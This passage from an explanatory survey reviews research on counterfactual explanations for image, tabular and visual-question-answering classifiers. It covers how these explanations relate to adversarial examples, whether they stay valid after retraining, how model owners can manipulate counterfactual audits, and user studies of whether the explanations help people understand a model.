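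DiDAE's lead in diversity, 71.8% compared with 22.8%, should be read with some caution. The oracle learned from the same attribute labels that supplied DiDAE's dictionary, so the oracle's axes match the directions in which DiDAE moves, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge. SCE scored 75.5 for diversity on blond hair in the 2025 study, which used a different classifier and measured changes across all 40 CelebA attributes. The later figures for DiME, ACE and SCE each come from a single run, because repeating them would have taken days of computing, while DiDAE's are averages over four. On portraits, DiDAE's speed advantage is too large for such details to matter. It shrinks elsewhere, and on the tissue images DiDAE made 0.35 counterfactuals a second, slightly fewer than FastDiME.

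DiDAE also works less well on varied photographs. On ImageNet, many edits that should have flipped the classifier's output no longer did so once decoded into images, and others rearranged the whole scene. For example, an edit meant to add railway tracks sometimes replaced the train with empty track. Bender and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that portraits are similar enough for a straight path between them to stay realistic, whereas photographs of trains fall into many separate kinds with nothing realistic in between.

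## What does a counterfactual reveal about the model, and where can it mislead?

A valid counterfactual proves only that a particular change to a particular input flips the model's output. If changing just an applicant's recorded sex flips a bank model's decision, that is enough to show that the model does not ignore sex, even if it treats everyone else fairly. People usually want to conclude more, for example that the model relies on the changed feature in general, that this feature matters most, or that the applicant should change it.

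### Three conclusions that need more evidence

Changing a feature may flip the model's decision for one applicant, but this doesn't show that the model uses that feature in general. A model might count savings only for people on low incomes, so changing savings would have no effect on other applicants' decisions. Or the output may have a small irregularity near one input, which a search for counterfactuals will readily find. Supporting the general claim requires making the same kind of change to many inputs and counting how often the output flips.

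A counterfactual also does not identify the most important feature. In the loan model, a unit of income counts twice as much as a unit of savings, but under one distance measure, the nearest counterfactual changed only savings.

Some of the changes in a counterfactual may be unnecessary. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that an input which is close to the factual, but not the closest possible, shows only what is sufficient for another output. Suppose a search raises the applicant's income to 4 and also changes her sex to male. The model approves, and sex looks like a reason, although the formula doesn't contain it. Undoing the changes one at a time shows that the change of sex was unnecessary, but this test can mislead. If the search raises both income and savings to 4, undoing either change still leaves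 an approval, so each looks unnecessary. Once one is undone, however, the other is needed for approval.

Changing one feature in the world can change others. A raise can also increase savings, for example, so advice about what to change needs a causal model. What a person enters on a form can also differ from her actual situation. Freiesleben imagines a loan application that asks for the number of pets, and an applicant who gets the loan by claiming two more than she has. The counterfactual is true of the model, but buying two dogs would not make her a better borrower. An auditor would still want to know that the number of pets entered can change the decision.

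### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual alternative for images is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. A heatmap shows which regions affected the output, but not which of their properties mattered. If it highlights the mouth, the cause could be the mouth's shape, its colour or the visible teeth. A counterfactual shows a mouth that would have led to a different output. Similarly, it can show that a dark patch on a scan would have to be smaller, or a bird's wing redder, for the output to change.

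Heatmaps have particular trouble with absent features. If adding a beard would change a classifier's output from "blond" to "non-blond", a heatmap of the clean-shaven portrait has no beard to mark. Bender and colleagues say heatmaps may also miss changes in image quality. In video, the decisive feature may not be in any single frame. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clips of a shape moving up, down, left or right, and their counterfactual for a "down" clip shows the same shape moving left.

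A heatmap covers the whole image at once, while a counterfactual shows one way to change the model's output. Many heatmaps also don't need a generative model, which could add its own content to the explanation.

### The same search produces attacks

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest change to an input that flips the model's prediction. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove that, for a linear model and suitable settings, Wachter's method returns exactly the same point as two well-known adversarial attacks.

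One of these attacks, DeepFool, changes the input by

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

where f(x) is the score, w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The loan model has weights of 2 and 1, so ‖w‖² is 5, and the refused applicant scores −2. DeepFool therefore adds 0.4 × (2, 1), or 0.8 to her income and 0.4 to her savings. This gives (3.8, 2.4), the counterfactual with the shortest straight-line distance. Nothing in the calculation determines whether the result is advice or an attack.

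For nonlinear models, Pawelczyk and colleagues treat the model as approximately linear near the input and derive limits on how far apart the two results can be. These limits are tighter for inputs close to the decision boundary.

They also compared methods that search inside a generative model, including C-CHVAE, which is meant for explanations, and NAE, which is meant for "natural" adversarial examples. These two minimise the same formula if they use the same generative model and the user freezes no features. The researchers then tested how similarly the methods ranked the changes to each feature on income and bail data. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.90 and 1.00 when an explanation method and an attack belonged to the same family. Across families it was often lower, for example between 0.63 and 0.74 for a neural network on the income data.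 The experiments covered only tabular data, and every feature was free to change, including ones such as age that a method for advising people would normally freeze.

### Where to draw the line

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) accepts that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and looks for the difference in meaning. A list of pixel values and a list of incomes and debts are the same kind of mathematical object, but people can describe a change in income in words. On this view, a counterfactual for an image fails as an explanation when nobody can say what has changed.

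Freiesleben objects that named features don't prevent attacks, as the pets on the loan form show. Conversely, methods that swap regions between photographs produce understandable changes without using any higher-level concepts from inside the model. He distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by whether the model is wrong about the changed input. If a classifier of handwritten digits never makes a mistake, the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9 for the classifier produces a real 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. A secondary difference, he notes, is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original, while an attack can succeed with a larger change.

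The criterion is clear, but it doesn't separate informative changes from uninformative ones. A blond woman with an added beard is still blond, so a classifier that switches to "non-blond" is wrong, and the picture is adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. Yet the picture reveals that the classifier relies on a spurious feature, and anyone can see what has changed. Applying the criterion also requires knowing the true class of the changed input, which is possible for hair colour but not for whether an invented loan applicant would have repaid. To understand a model, it is more useful to ask whether the change has a recognisable meaning and whether the model responds to that meaning in other inputs too.

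### Realistic images can still be adversarial

Freiesleben also explains why counterfactual searches on images so often find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs from different classes tend to lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore probably one the classifier never learned to handle. He argues that such inputs are often realistic but unlike anything in the training data.

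Restricting the search to the data manifold removes noise that no camera would record, but it does not remove the isolated flips among realistic images that Bender and colleagues designed SCE to avoid. A search for the smallest realistic change tends to find these flips because they change the output with the smallest edit.

In the paper that introduced DiDAE, Bender and colleagues compared methods on hair colour and checked whether each change that flipped the classifier also flipped a separately trained imitation of it. Only 19.9% of DiME's changes did, along with 28.5% of FastDiME's and 32.7% of ACE's, although all three methods use a diffusion model to keep images realistic. In the examples shown, DiME and ACE mostly flipped the classifier with faint, low-contrast changes. The rate was 96.5% for SCE, which searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, and 82.7% for DiDAE.

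### When one edit changes two features

A recognisable edit may still not show why the classifier's prediction changed. A generative model learns which features occur together in its training images. If few of the blond people in those images are men, asking for blond hair can also make the face more feminine, so the classifier receives both changes at once.

Suppose two classifiers score portraits for blondness and maleness, each measured from −1 to 1, and label a portrait "blond" when the score is above zero. Classifier A relies mainly on hair and classifier B mainly on sex. The original portrait shows a dark-haired man with a blondness of −0.6 and a maleness of 0.8, and the edit changes these values to 0.6 and −0.5:

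| Portrait | A: 2 × blondness − maleness | B: blondness − 2 × maleness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Hair and sex changed | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Only hair changed | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Only sex changed | −0.7 | 0.4 |

The combined edit flips both classifiers' predictions, so we can't use it to tell a reasonable classifier from a badly biased one. We can tell them apart with separate edits, because changing only the hair flips A's prediction but not B's, and changing only the sex flips B's but not A's. The edits that fail to flip a prediction are as informative here as the ones that succeed, but a method that returns only successful flips would omit them.

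An edit that changes several features at once can also be faithful to the classifier, since the shortest step across the decision boundary changes every feature the classifier uses. A viewer who sees only a single edited image can't tell whether the classifier or the generator caused the features to change together.

### Verified flips

DiDAE changes one direction at a time in the encoder's vector space, but the decoder may not draw what the vector specifies. Bender and colleagues therefore added a check, which they use to find the directions that a classifier depends on:

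1. A simple linear model learns to imitate the classifier from the coefficients of all the directions. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, and the directions that remain are the candidates.
2. For each image and each candidate, a calculation determines whether the edit would flip the imitation. Only edits that pass go any further.
3. The decoder turns the edited vector into a picture, and the real classifier has to give this picture a different class.
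4. The encoder turns the picture back into a vector, and the intended coefficient has to have moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes all four steps is a verified flip. Without the last step, a flip could count as evidence for a direction even if the decoder had changed something else instead.

The check made a large difference for a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. The researchers had planted a spurious feature by training it only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The water-jet direction flipped the imitation for 444 images and the real classifier for 109, and 92 of those flips passed the check. Another direction, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", came second with 309 flips of the imitation, but only 4 were verified. This second direction would have looked like a major influence on the classifier if judged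 by the imitation alone.

These counts cover many images, so they support a general claim about the classifier better than any single picture can. But the last step checks only the sign of one coefficient. The others can change too, so a hair edit that also changed the person's sex could pass. Forty of the railway-track edits passed, although such edits often redrew the whole scene. Bender and colleagues also point out that a verified direction may not mean anything to people, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

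### What the usual measures miss

An invisible adversarial change would probably score very well on the standard measures for face images. It flips the classifier's prediction, the person remains recognisable, no labelled attribute changes, and the picture is almost identical to a real photograph. Bender and colleagues left such measures of realism and closeness out of their evaluation of DiDAE, partly because an edit can score well on closeness by spreading many tiny changes over the whole image.

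They warn that their replacement, which requires the flip to work on a second network as well, misses adversarial patterns that fool every classifier trained on the same data. If such a pattern also affects the network that scores blondness and maleness, it can get high diversity and sparsity scores. They believe this is how SCE's painted masks and textures scored so highly on portraits.

Each measure also covers a different selection of edits. Sparsity is averaged only over successful flips, so a method could score well by making one sparse edit and failing on everything else. A method that replaced every photograph with a typical example of the other class would have a perfect flip rate but explain nothing. Bender and colleagues therefore published every attempt on 16 randomly drawn portraits. They give most weight to whether training on the edited images makes a classifier more accurate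 on balanced data, because meaningless edits should not improve it. Even this measure is coarse, since a few good edits may be enough to improve a classifier on an easy dataset.

### Many answers to one question

The refused loan applicant may get an explanation that cites her income, her savings or both, depending on how the method measures distance between inputs. All of these explanations are true, but an organisation could choose the least embarrassing one. If a hair-colour classifier uses both hair and sex, a single counterfactual picture with darker hair suggests that it works properly, and only a second picture with a beard reveals that it also uses sex.

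Reporting a diverse set of counterfactuals, as DiCE and SCE do, reduces the risk of such an omission. Bender and colleagues argue that correcting a model requires such a set, because a model may have several flaws at the same input. But even a diverse set doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing, because its members depend on the distance measure, the generative model and the number of counterfactuals the user requests.

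### Explanations that expire

A counterfactual describes one trained model, so it may no longer hold after an organisation retrains that model. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested whether small changes in training invalidate counterfactuals in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. For each of six tabular datasets, they trained a neural network, computed counterfactuals for it and trained 100 near-copies. The copies were trained either without one of the training examples or with a different random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. They measured the invalidation rate, which is the share of cases in which a copy gives the counterfactual a different class from the original network.

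On German credit data, removing one training example invalidated between 28% and 41% of the counterfactuals from three methods that minimise distance, and changing the random seed invalidated between 56% and 61%. The highest rate was on a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures, where either change invalidated 94% of one method's counterfactuals.

Moving a counterfactual further past the decision boundary helps prevent invalidation in a linear model, which has only one boundary, but may not in a neural network. A neural network's boundary bends and may have several parts, so a step away from one part can end close to another. Black and colleagues found that distance from the original input explained no more than 6% of the variation in invalidation on five of six datasets, and at most 17% on the sixth.

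Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the model is more confident and its output changes more slowly. It does this by maximising the model's average output along a straight line from an all-zero input to the candidate, using ten points to approximate the average. On German credit data, this reduced invalidation to zero after one training example was removed and to between 6% and 12% after the random seed was changed. On three of the datasets, invalidation stayed at 2% or less.

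The more stable counterfactuals were also farther from the original inputs. On the German data they were between 1.4 and 3 times as far away, and on one other credit dataset the distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71 for one starting method. Searching inside a generative model also made counterfactuals more stable, but usually required even larger changes. The theory behind the new method covers only retraining of a network's last layer. It limits how much the nearby boundary can shift, but doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid. The experiments didn't include larger changes that a bank might make to its model, such as adding a year of new training data or switching to another type of network.

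A counterfactual may no longer hold after the model is retrained, and how much that matters depends on its purpose. An applicant who spends two years following the advice needs it to still work on the new model. For an auditor, the counterfactual still correctly describes the model that made the decision. But if retraining with a new random seed would undo the change in prediction, that change reflects an accident of training more than a pattern in the data, and the auditor shouldn't expect the next model to behave the same way.

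### Models built to mislead an audit

Auditors can use counterfactuals to compare groups. If women who were refused a loan would need much larger changes than men to get approval, the model may be treating them unfairly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner can pass this test while making approval much easier for one group.

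Searches such as Wachter's can get stuck in local minima, so their result depends on the starting point. A model's owner can exploit this to hide unequal treatment from an auditor. The owner first learns a small, fixed change δ that moves members of the favoured group close to approval. The owner then trains the network so that searches from the original inputs end at distant counterfactuals for both groups, while searches from the favoured group's inputs plus δ end at near ones. An auditor who uses the original inputs sees equal treatment, but the owner adds δ before running the search for favoured people. In one illustration with a loan model, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

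On a dataset for predicting violent crime in American communities, the average distance to a counterfactual under Wachter's method was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. Adding δ reduced the distance for the other communities to 1.8, a twentyfold drop. For the other methods on this dataset, and for all the methods on German credit data, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, losing at most 3.3 percentage points. Generating several counterfactuals did not prevent this, since when DiCE produced four for each input in the crime data, adding δ still cut the distance to the closest one by a factor of 4.5.

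Every counterfactual in these audits is valid, since it does change the model's prediction. The error is in assuming that the search has found the nearest one. Running the model on a counterfactual confirms that the prediction changes, but not that no closer counterfactual exists. Slack and colleagues therefore call for methods that guarantee optimality. Exact solvers can do this for some models, though they don't always scale to large networks.

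Slack and colleagues also tested simpler defences. When the auditor added random noise to the starting point, the advantage from δ under Wachter's method shrank to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Limiting the search to fewer features and using a network with a quarter of the parameters each weakened the manipulation too, although the smaller network's accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. They assume that the model's owner knows which search the auditor will use, which they consider realistic because public agencies often publish their test procedures. They did not test whether a model trained to fool one search would also fool another.

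## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand a model?

Running a model is enough to check that a counterfactual is true of it, but only an experiment with people can show whether the counterfactual helps them understand the model. Such experiments are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 7% of papers on counterfactual methods used user studies to compare alternative methods.

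The experiments also measure different outcomes. In some, participants rate how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they feel they understand it. In others, they predict the model's output for new inputs, or say which features the model uses, which tests whether they can detect a bias. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies covering all kinds of explanation. Explanations tended to improve people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tests of that understanding. The best evidence that counterfactuals help is for bias detection, and they help people detect only some biases.

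### Finding the features a classifier uses

Researchers can mark participants' answers only if they know which features the classifier uses, and with photographs they seldom do. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) therefore used artificial images generated by Two4Two, a program that Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) presented in a paper of the same name. Each image shows one of two invented animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved towards the middle of its body, and a "Stretchy" has that pair moved outwards. The program can change the legs, the animal's colour, the shape of the blocks, the posture and the background independently.

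Leg position ranges from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so leg position doesn't determine the class between 0.48 and 0.52. In this range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by learning colour. Outside this range, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, although leg position already determines the class there. Background and posture had no link with the class.

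A classifier may not use a link planted in its training data, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the output. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Background changes flipped predictions in no consistent direction. Changes in colour accounted for 75% of the variation in the output's response and shape for 31%, compared with less than 1% for the background. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant to this classifier, and that background and posture are not.

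The researchers recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and randomly assigned each to one of three displays. The baseline showed 50 images in five columns, ranging from animals classified as Peekies with high confidence to animals classified as Stretchies with high confidence. In the counterfactual display, each row showed a single animal changing gradually from one class to the other. The classifier was an invertible network, so the researchers could shift an image's internal representation along the classifier's weights and turn the result back into a picture without a separate generator. The third display showed "concepts", patterns that an algorithm had found inside the network, as rows of example images with the matching regions highlighted.

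Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written reasons were copied or showed that they had misunderstood the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the other 192:

| Attribute (correct answer) | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Predictions only (71) | Concepts (59) |
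|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Sixt and colleagues expected counterfactuals to beat the baseline, but the overall difference of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). People shown concepts scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. The concept highlights often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

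Counterfactuals and the baseline had similar totals, but counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour, and misled some of them about the background. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

Colour was the hardest relevant attribute to find from predictions alone. In a preliminary study with the same kind of display, only 49% of 43 participants found it, and Schuessler and colleagues had earlier reported that 43% of 30 people found a similar bias. Many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every image, so when they saw both red and blue Peekies they concluded that colour didn't matter. A counterfactual row probably avoids this mistake because it shows the same animal turning redder as it becomes a Stretchy, so nobody has to compare frequencies across 50 images.

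Participants made errors about the background because it changed slightly along the rows. Twenty-one noticed the change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the background was relevant. The researchers trained another network to measure the attributes and confirmed that the background did shift, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. So even a faint side effect of an edit can lead people to a false conclusion about the classifier.

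Participants in this study judged a list of five attributes, whereas someone auditing a real classifier must first think of the feature to ask about. Counterfactuals might be more useful there, since an edited picture can draw attention to a feature that nobody had listed, but the study didn't test this. The results may not carry over to diffusion methods, which edit much more varied photographs. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a study in which 100 crowd workers judged diffusion-generated images and written reports about a classifier's gender bias. Those images illustrate features that a classifier responds to and are not edited versions of an input, so the study provides only indirect evidence about counterfactuals.

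### Predicting a model's output and getting a better one

Experiments have had mixed results on whether counterfactuals help people predict a model's output. Delaney and colleagues describe one by Warren and colleagues that used a simulated app giving advice on drink-driving. People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's output for new cases better than people who had seen causal explanations or no explanation. In another experiment, by van der Waa and colleagues, an app advised people with diabetes on insulin, and neither counterfactuals nor examples improved predictions of its advice. Participants also followed the app's advice when it was wrong.

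The direction of a counterfactual may affect how useful it is. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, recruited 161 people for an online game and analysed data from 158. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how much of each of five plants to feed a group of aliens, and a model determined how much the group grew or shrank. Under the model's hidden rule, growth rose with the amount of one plant, up to five portions, but only if the meal also contained one or two portions of another.

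After every second round, one group of players saw a similar meal that would have given a better result, which the researchers call an upward counterfactual. Another group saw a downward counterfactual, a meal that would have given a worse result. A mixed group saw one of each, and a control group saw only a summary of its own choices. Each group had about 40 players.

Players shown upward counterfactuals had significantly more aliens than the control group from round 4 onwards, and more than every other group from round 8. The mixed group beat the control group in the last five rounds. Downward counterfactuals gave no detectable advantage over no explanation.

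The upward group's success doesn't show that its members understood the model. An upward counterfactual is a better meal, so a player can copy it without working out the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked afterwards which plants mattered, the upward group averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 10, the downward group 5.2 and the control group 6.7. Only the difference between the upward and downward groups was significant. The control group's average may be too high, because many of its members answered "I do not know" and the analysis dropped those answers. Still, the questionnaire provides no evidence that upward counterfactuals taught people more about the rule than playing the game alone did.

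Participants' satisfaction did not reflect either result. The upward and control groups rated the clarity and usefulness of their feedback almost identically (0.756 and 0.760 on a scale up to 1), and ratings did not differ significantly among the four groups. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have missed the large effect on performance.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

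Counterfactuals can also be used to teach people. Goyal and colleagues used their explanations, which swap regions between photographs, to teach 26 graduate students in machine learning to distinguish pairs of bird species. In each session, a student practised on nine pictures and then classified five more from memory. After a mistake in practice, some students saw the regions that distinguish the two species for the classifier, others saw an ordinary heatmap, and the rest learned only that they were wrong.

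Students shown counterfactuals answered 78.77% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74.29% for those shown heatmaps and 71.09% for those given no explanation. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95%, but the advantage over no explanation reached only 87%, and the advantage over heatmaps reached only 51%. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. This gap is larger, but the group was very small.

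*SCOUT* (2020) reports a clearer effect from a similar test. It highlighted only the counterfactual regions during practice, so that learners couldn't rely on anything else in the picture. These learners scored 95%, compared with 77% for those who practised on whole images and 60% for those who saw random regions. Vandenhende and colleagues found that people learned better when the two regions showed the same part of the bird. But they deliberately chose images on which their method matched parts better than competing methods did, so the size of the benefit is not typical.

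All these tests measured what people learned about birds. A student may learn that a yellow patch on the wing separates two species without knowing whether the classifier relies on that patch in other photographs, or whether it also uses the branch the bird is sitting on. Counterfactuals can therefore be good teaching material even if they help people understand little about the model.

### Which counterfactuals people prefer

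In the loan study by Choudhury and colleagues, crowd workers chose the nearer of two counterfactuals in less than two-thirds of cases, although most search methods assume that people want the nearest one. Counting changed features matched slightly more of their choices, about 69%. The researchers' own weighted distance matched far fewer, but they had selected only pairs on which it disagreed with the standard distance, so its low score follows directly from the standard distance's score.

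Their second study supports tailoring distances to each person. In the first interview, participants chose between 25 pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate weights for how hard each person found each change. In the second, participants preferred the option that was nearer by their own weights in 80.2% of cases. Participants also had firm limits. For example, one would not accept advice to raise a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures made no difference.

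The model that combines personal weights with such limits deserves less confidence than its high accuracy suggests. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but this is a small sample, and the choices came from the same interviews that inspired the model. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that it may be overfitted to them.

A larger study also found that the standard measures poorly predict people's opinions of counterfactuals. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Seven automatic measures, including sparsity and proximity, generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining several measures did not reliably improve the predictions. With no more than 30 counterfactuals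 per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a measure would need to correlate strongly with human judgement to replace it.

Participants rated each counterfactual on five qualities, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Their ratings largely rose and fell together, and a single underlying score accounted for 74% of the variation. People who call an explanation understandable may therefore mostly mean that they like it, which is another reason not to treat such ratings as a test of understanding.

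Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. The students edited each image to help the program recognise the right digit. The researchers then compared these edits with the results of four automatic methods, including Wachter's.

The students changed the images much more than three of the four methods did, even when the instructions asked for the smallest possible change. Their edited digits also looked more typical of the correct class, and the network classified them with higher confidence. In a small follow-up with drawings, five students added rotor blades to correct a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom, whereas the automatic methods made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

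The comparison may overstate how typical one person's edits are, because the researchers first averaged all the students' versions of each image, which smooths out individual quirks. Asking people to help the program also encourages them to draw a clear digit. Nobody tested whether larger edits help a viewer understand the network. They could even make it harder to understand, since a perfectly drawn 5 shows what a 5 looks like but not how small a change would have switched the network's answer.

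## How are counterfactuals used to examine visual question answering?

In visual question answering (VQA), where a counterfactual can change the image, the question or both, whether a change should affect the answer depends on the question. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a white shirt and a green tie, with a chair behind him, and the question is "What colour is the tie?" There are four basic cases:

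| | The right answer changes | The right answer is still "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Change the image | Make the tie red | Remove the chair |
| Change the question | "What colour is the shirt?" | "Which colour is his tie?" |

If we make the tie red and also ask about the shirt, the right answer is "white", and the edit to the tie no longer matters.

Testing a model properly requires both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. Suppose the question is about the color of a tie. Removing chairs from the image will never expose a model that ignores the image and always answers "green", because the correct answer stays the same. If only the tie is edited, a model whose answer changes after any edit will seem to be responding to the tie.

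Changing only the question can expose inconsistent answers. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) cites earlier work in which a model answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?" *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) presents a harder test that adds an imagined condition to the question and leaves the image unchanged. For the man with the tie, one could ask how many ties would be visible if he took his off. The dataset has 3,144 of these questions with real images and 3,000 with synthetic ones. A model may recognise everything in the picture and still answer wrongly because it reasons poorly about the condition.

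### Editing the image until the answer changes

In *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA*, Pan, Goyal and Lee (2019) trained a network to produce counterfactual explanations for a VQA model. The network takes a photograph, the question and the answer, and returns an edited photograph. Its training loss has the usual terms for changing the VQA model's output and keeping the edit small, plus one from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell edited images from real ones. The question has to be part of the input because it determines which edits are relevant. For example, recolouring a skateboard's wheels is useful for a question about the wheels but irrelevant to one about the board.

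The edits lowered the VQA model's accuracy from 64.33% to 57.64% overall, and from 72.64% to 34.02% on questions starting "what color". Some of the colour edits were convincing. When the network turned a doughnut's pink frosting white, both the model and a human viewer changed their answer to "white". For the same doughnut, the question "What is next to the doughnut?" produced an adversarial example, in which the model's answer changed from "bag" to "plate" although the viewer still saw a bag. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because "white" and "plate" both count as errors against the original answers.

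The colour edits also spread to objects that the question wasn't about. A question about an old man's shirt changed the colour of a woman's shirt as well. Boukhers, Hartmann and Jürjens (2022), in *COIN*, tried to prevent this with Grad-CAM, a method that makes a heatmap from the model's gradients. The heatmap M has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and COIN uses it to blend a redrawn image with the original:

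final image = M · redrawn image + (1 − M) · original image

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the original and 0.8 in the redrawn image. If M is 0.9, the result is 0.74, so most of the edit is kept. If M is 0.1, the result is 0.26 and the pixel hardly changes. COIN also penalises changes more heavily where M is low.

Boukhers and colleagues generated 12,096 images for questions about colour and shape, and 37.82% of them changed the VQA model's answer. They then asked 94 people to judge a sample. In 50.1% of cases, participants said that the edit concerned the object in the question. In 32.2%, they said that the edit was somewhere else, covered other regions too or reached only a small part of the object. In the rest, they couldn't tell.

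The heatmap shows which regions the model used, and these may not include the object in the question. In one example, the model answered "red and white" when the right answer was "black". The heatmap was centred on the wrong part of the picture, so COIN edited that part. The edit is a fair explanation of the model's mistake, but a user who doesn't already know where to look may not recognise it as one.

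Even when an edit changes the answer, the reason may be unclear. Boukhers and colleagues found that the heatmap sometimes moved after the edit, so the new answer could have come from a different region rather than the new colour. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. They suggest that it may mean the model is confident or doesn't use the image, but it could equally mean that the generator made too small a change.

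### Removing objects

The alternative is to choose the edit without using the model, and then check the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues did this by removing objects from photographs with an automatic inpainting network. Their first test removed objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the right answer should stay the same. They did not remove large objects or objects that overlapped too much with one in the question, and they used only questions on which all ten human annotators had given the same answer. Their second test removed one of the objects to be counted in a counting question, so the answer should fall by one.

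They call an answer "flipped" if it doesn't behave as it should. In the first test, that means any change. In the second, it means anything other than one less than the model's answer for the original photograph. They tested a simple network (CNN+LSTM), one that weights image regions by relevance (SAAA) and one that splits the question into sub-tasks (SNMN). All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy on original photographs | Flipped, irrelevant object removed | Of these: right to wrong | Of these: wrong to right | Flipped, counted object removed |
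|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.21 | 17.89 | 7.44 | 6.93 | 81.41 |
| SAAA | 70.26 | 7.85 | 3.47 | 2.79 | 78.44 |
| SNMN | 66.04 | 6.52 | 2.85 | 2.55 | 78.92 |

The most accurate model was not the most consistent. Some flips also suggest which spurious feature a model had used. Models gave the right colour for a balloon after a pink umbrella was removed, and correctly identified a kitchen they had mistaken for a bathroom after a bowl was removed.

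Agarwal and colleagues give special weight to answers that changed from wrong to right. They argue that if an edit merely disturbed the model at random, the model would pick the right answer from 3,000 possible ones in about 0.013% of cases, far below the 6.93% they observed for the simplest model. This comparison overstates the evidence for their conclusion, because a disturbed model doesn't choose evenly among 3,000 answers. If "pink" and "white" had similar scores, a slight disturbance could change the answer in either direction, which would also explain why changes to the right answer were nearly as common as changes away from it.

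Inpainting itself could cause such a disturbance. Three people checked 4,960 edits that had flipped at least one model's answer, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the expected answer was still correct. So most flips were real errors, but this doesn't establish that the missing object caused them. Repainting a patch of empty background would help to separate the effect of removing an object from that of repainting.

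The counting results look worse than they are because a model that miscounts the original photograph can flip even if it counts the edited one correctly. In 29% to 32% of all cases, a model was right before the edit and wrong after it, which is still a high rate for removing a single object.

### Right answers without the right evidence

A model can also pass these tests by guessing. Boukhers and colleagues cite a finding that, in the early dataset VQAv1, answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a…" was right 87% of the time, without looking at the image. For its successor, VQA v2, people were therefore asked to find a similar photograph with a different answer for each question. These pairs work like counterfactuals and contain no traces of editing, but the two photographs can differ in more than one respect.

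Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often correct answers rely on the relevant part of the image. They tested two older models, UpDn and LXMERT, on two out-of-distribution tests. In these tests, as in the better-known benchmark VQA-CP, the usual answers from the training data are less common. Between 64% and 68% of the models' correct answers did not rely on the objects that annotators had marked as relevant. The share depends on how complete the annotations are, but it is too large to treat a correct answer as proof that the model used the right evidence.

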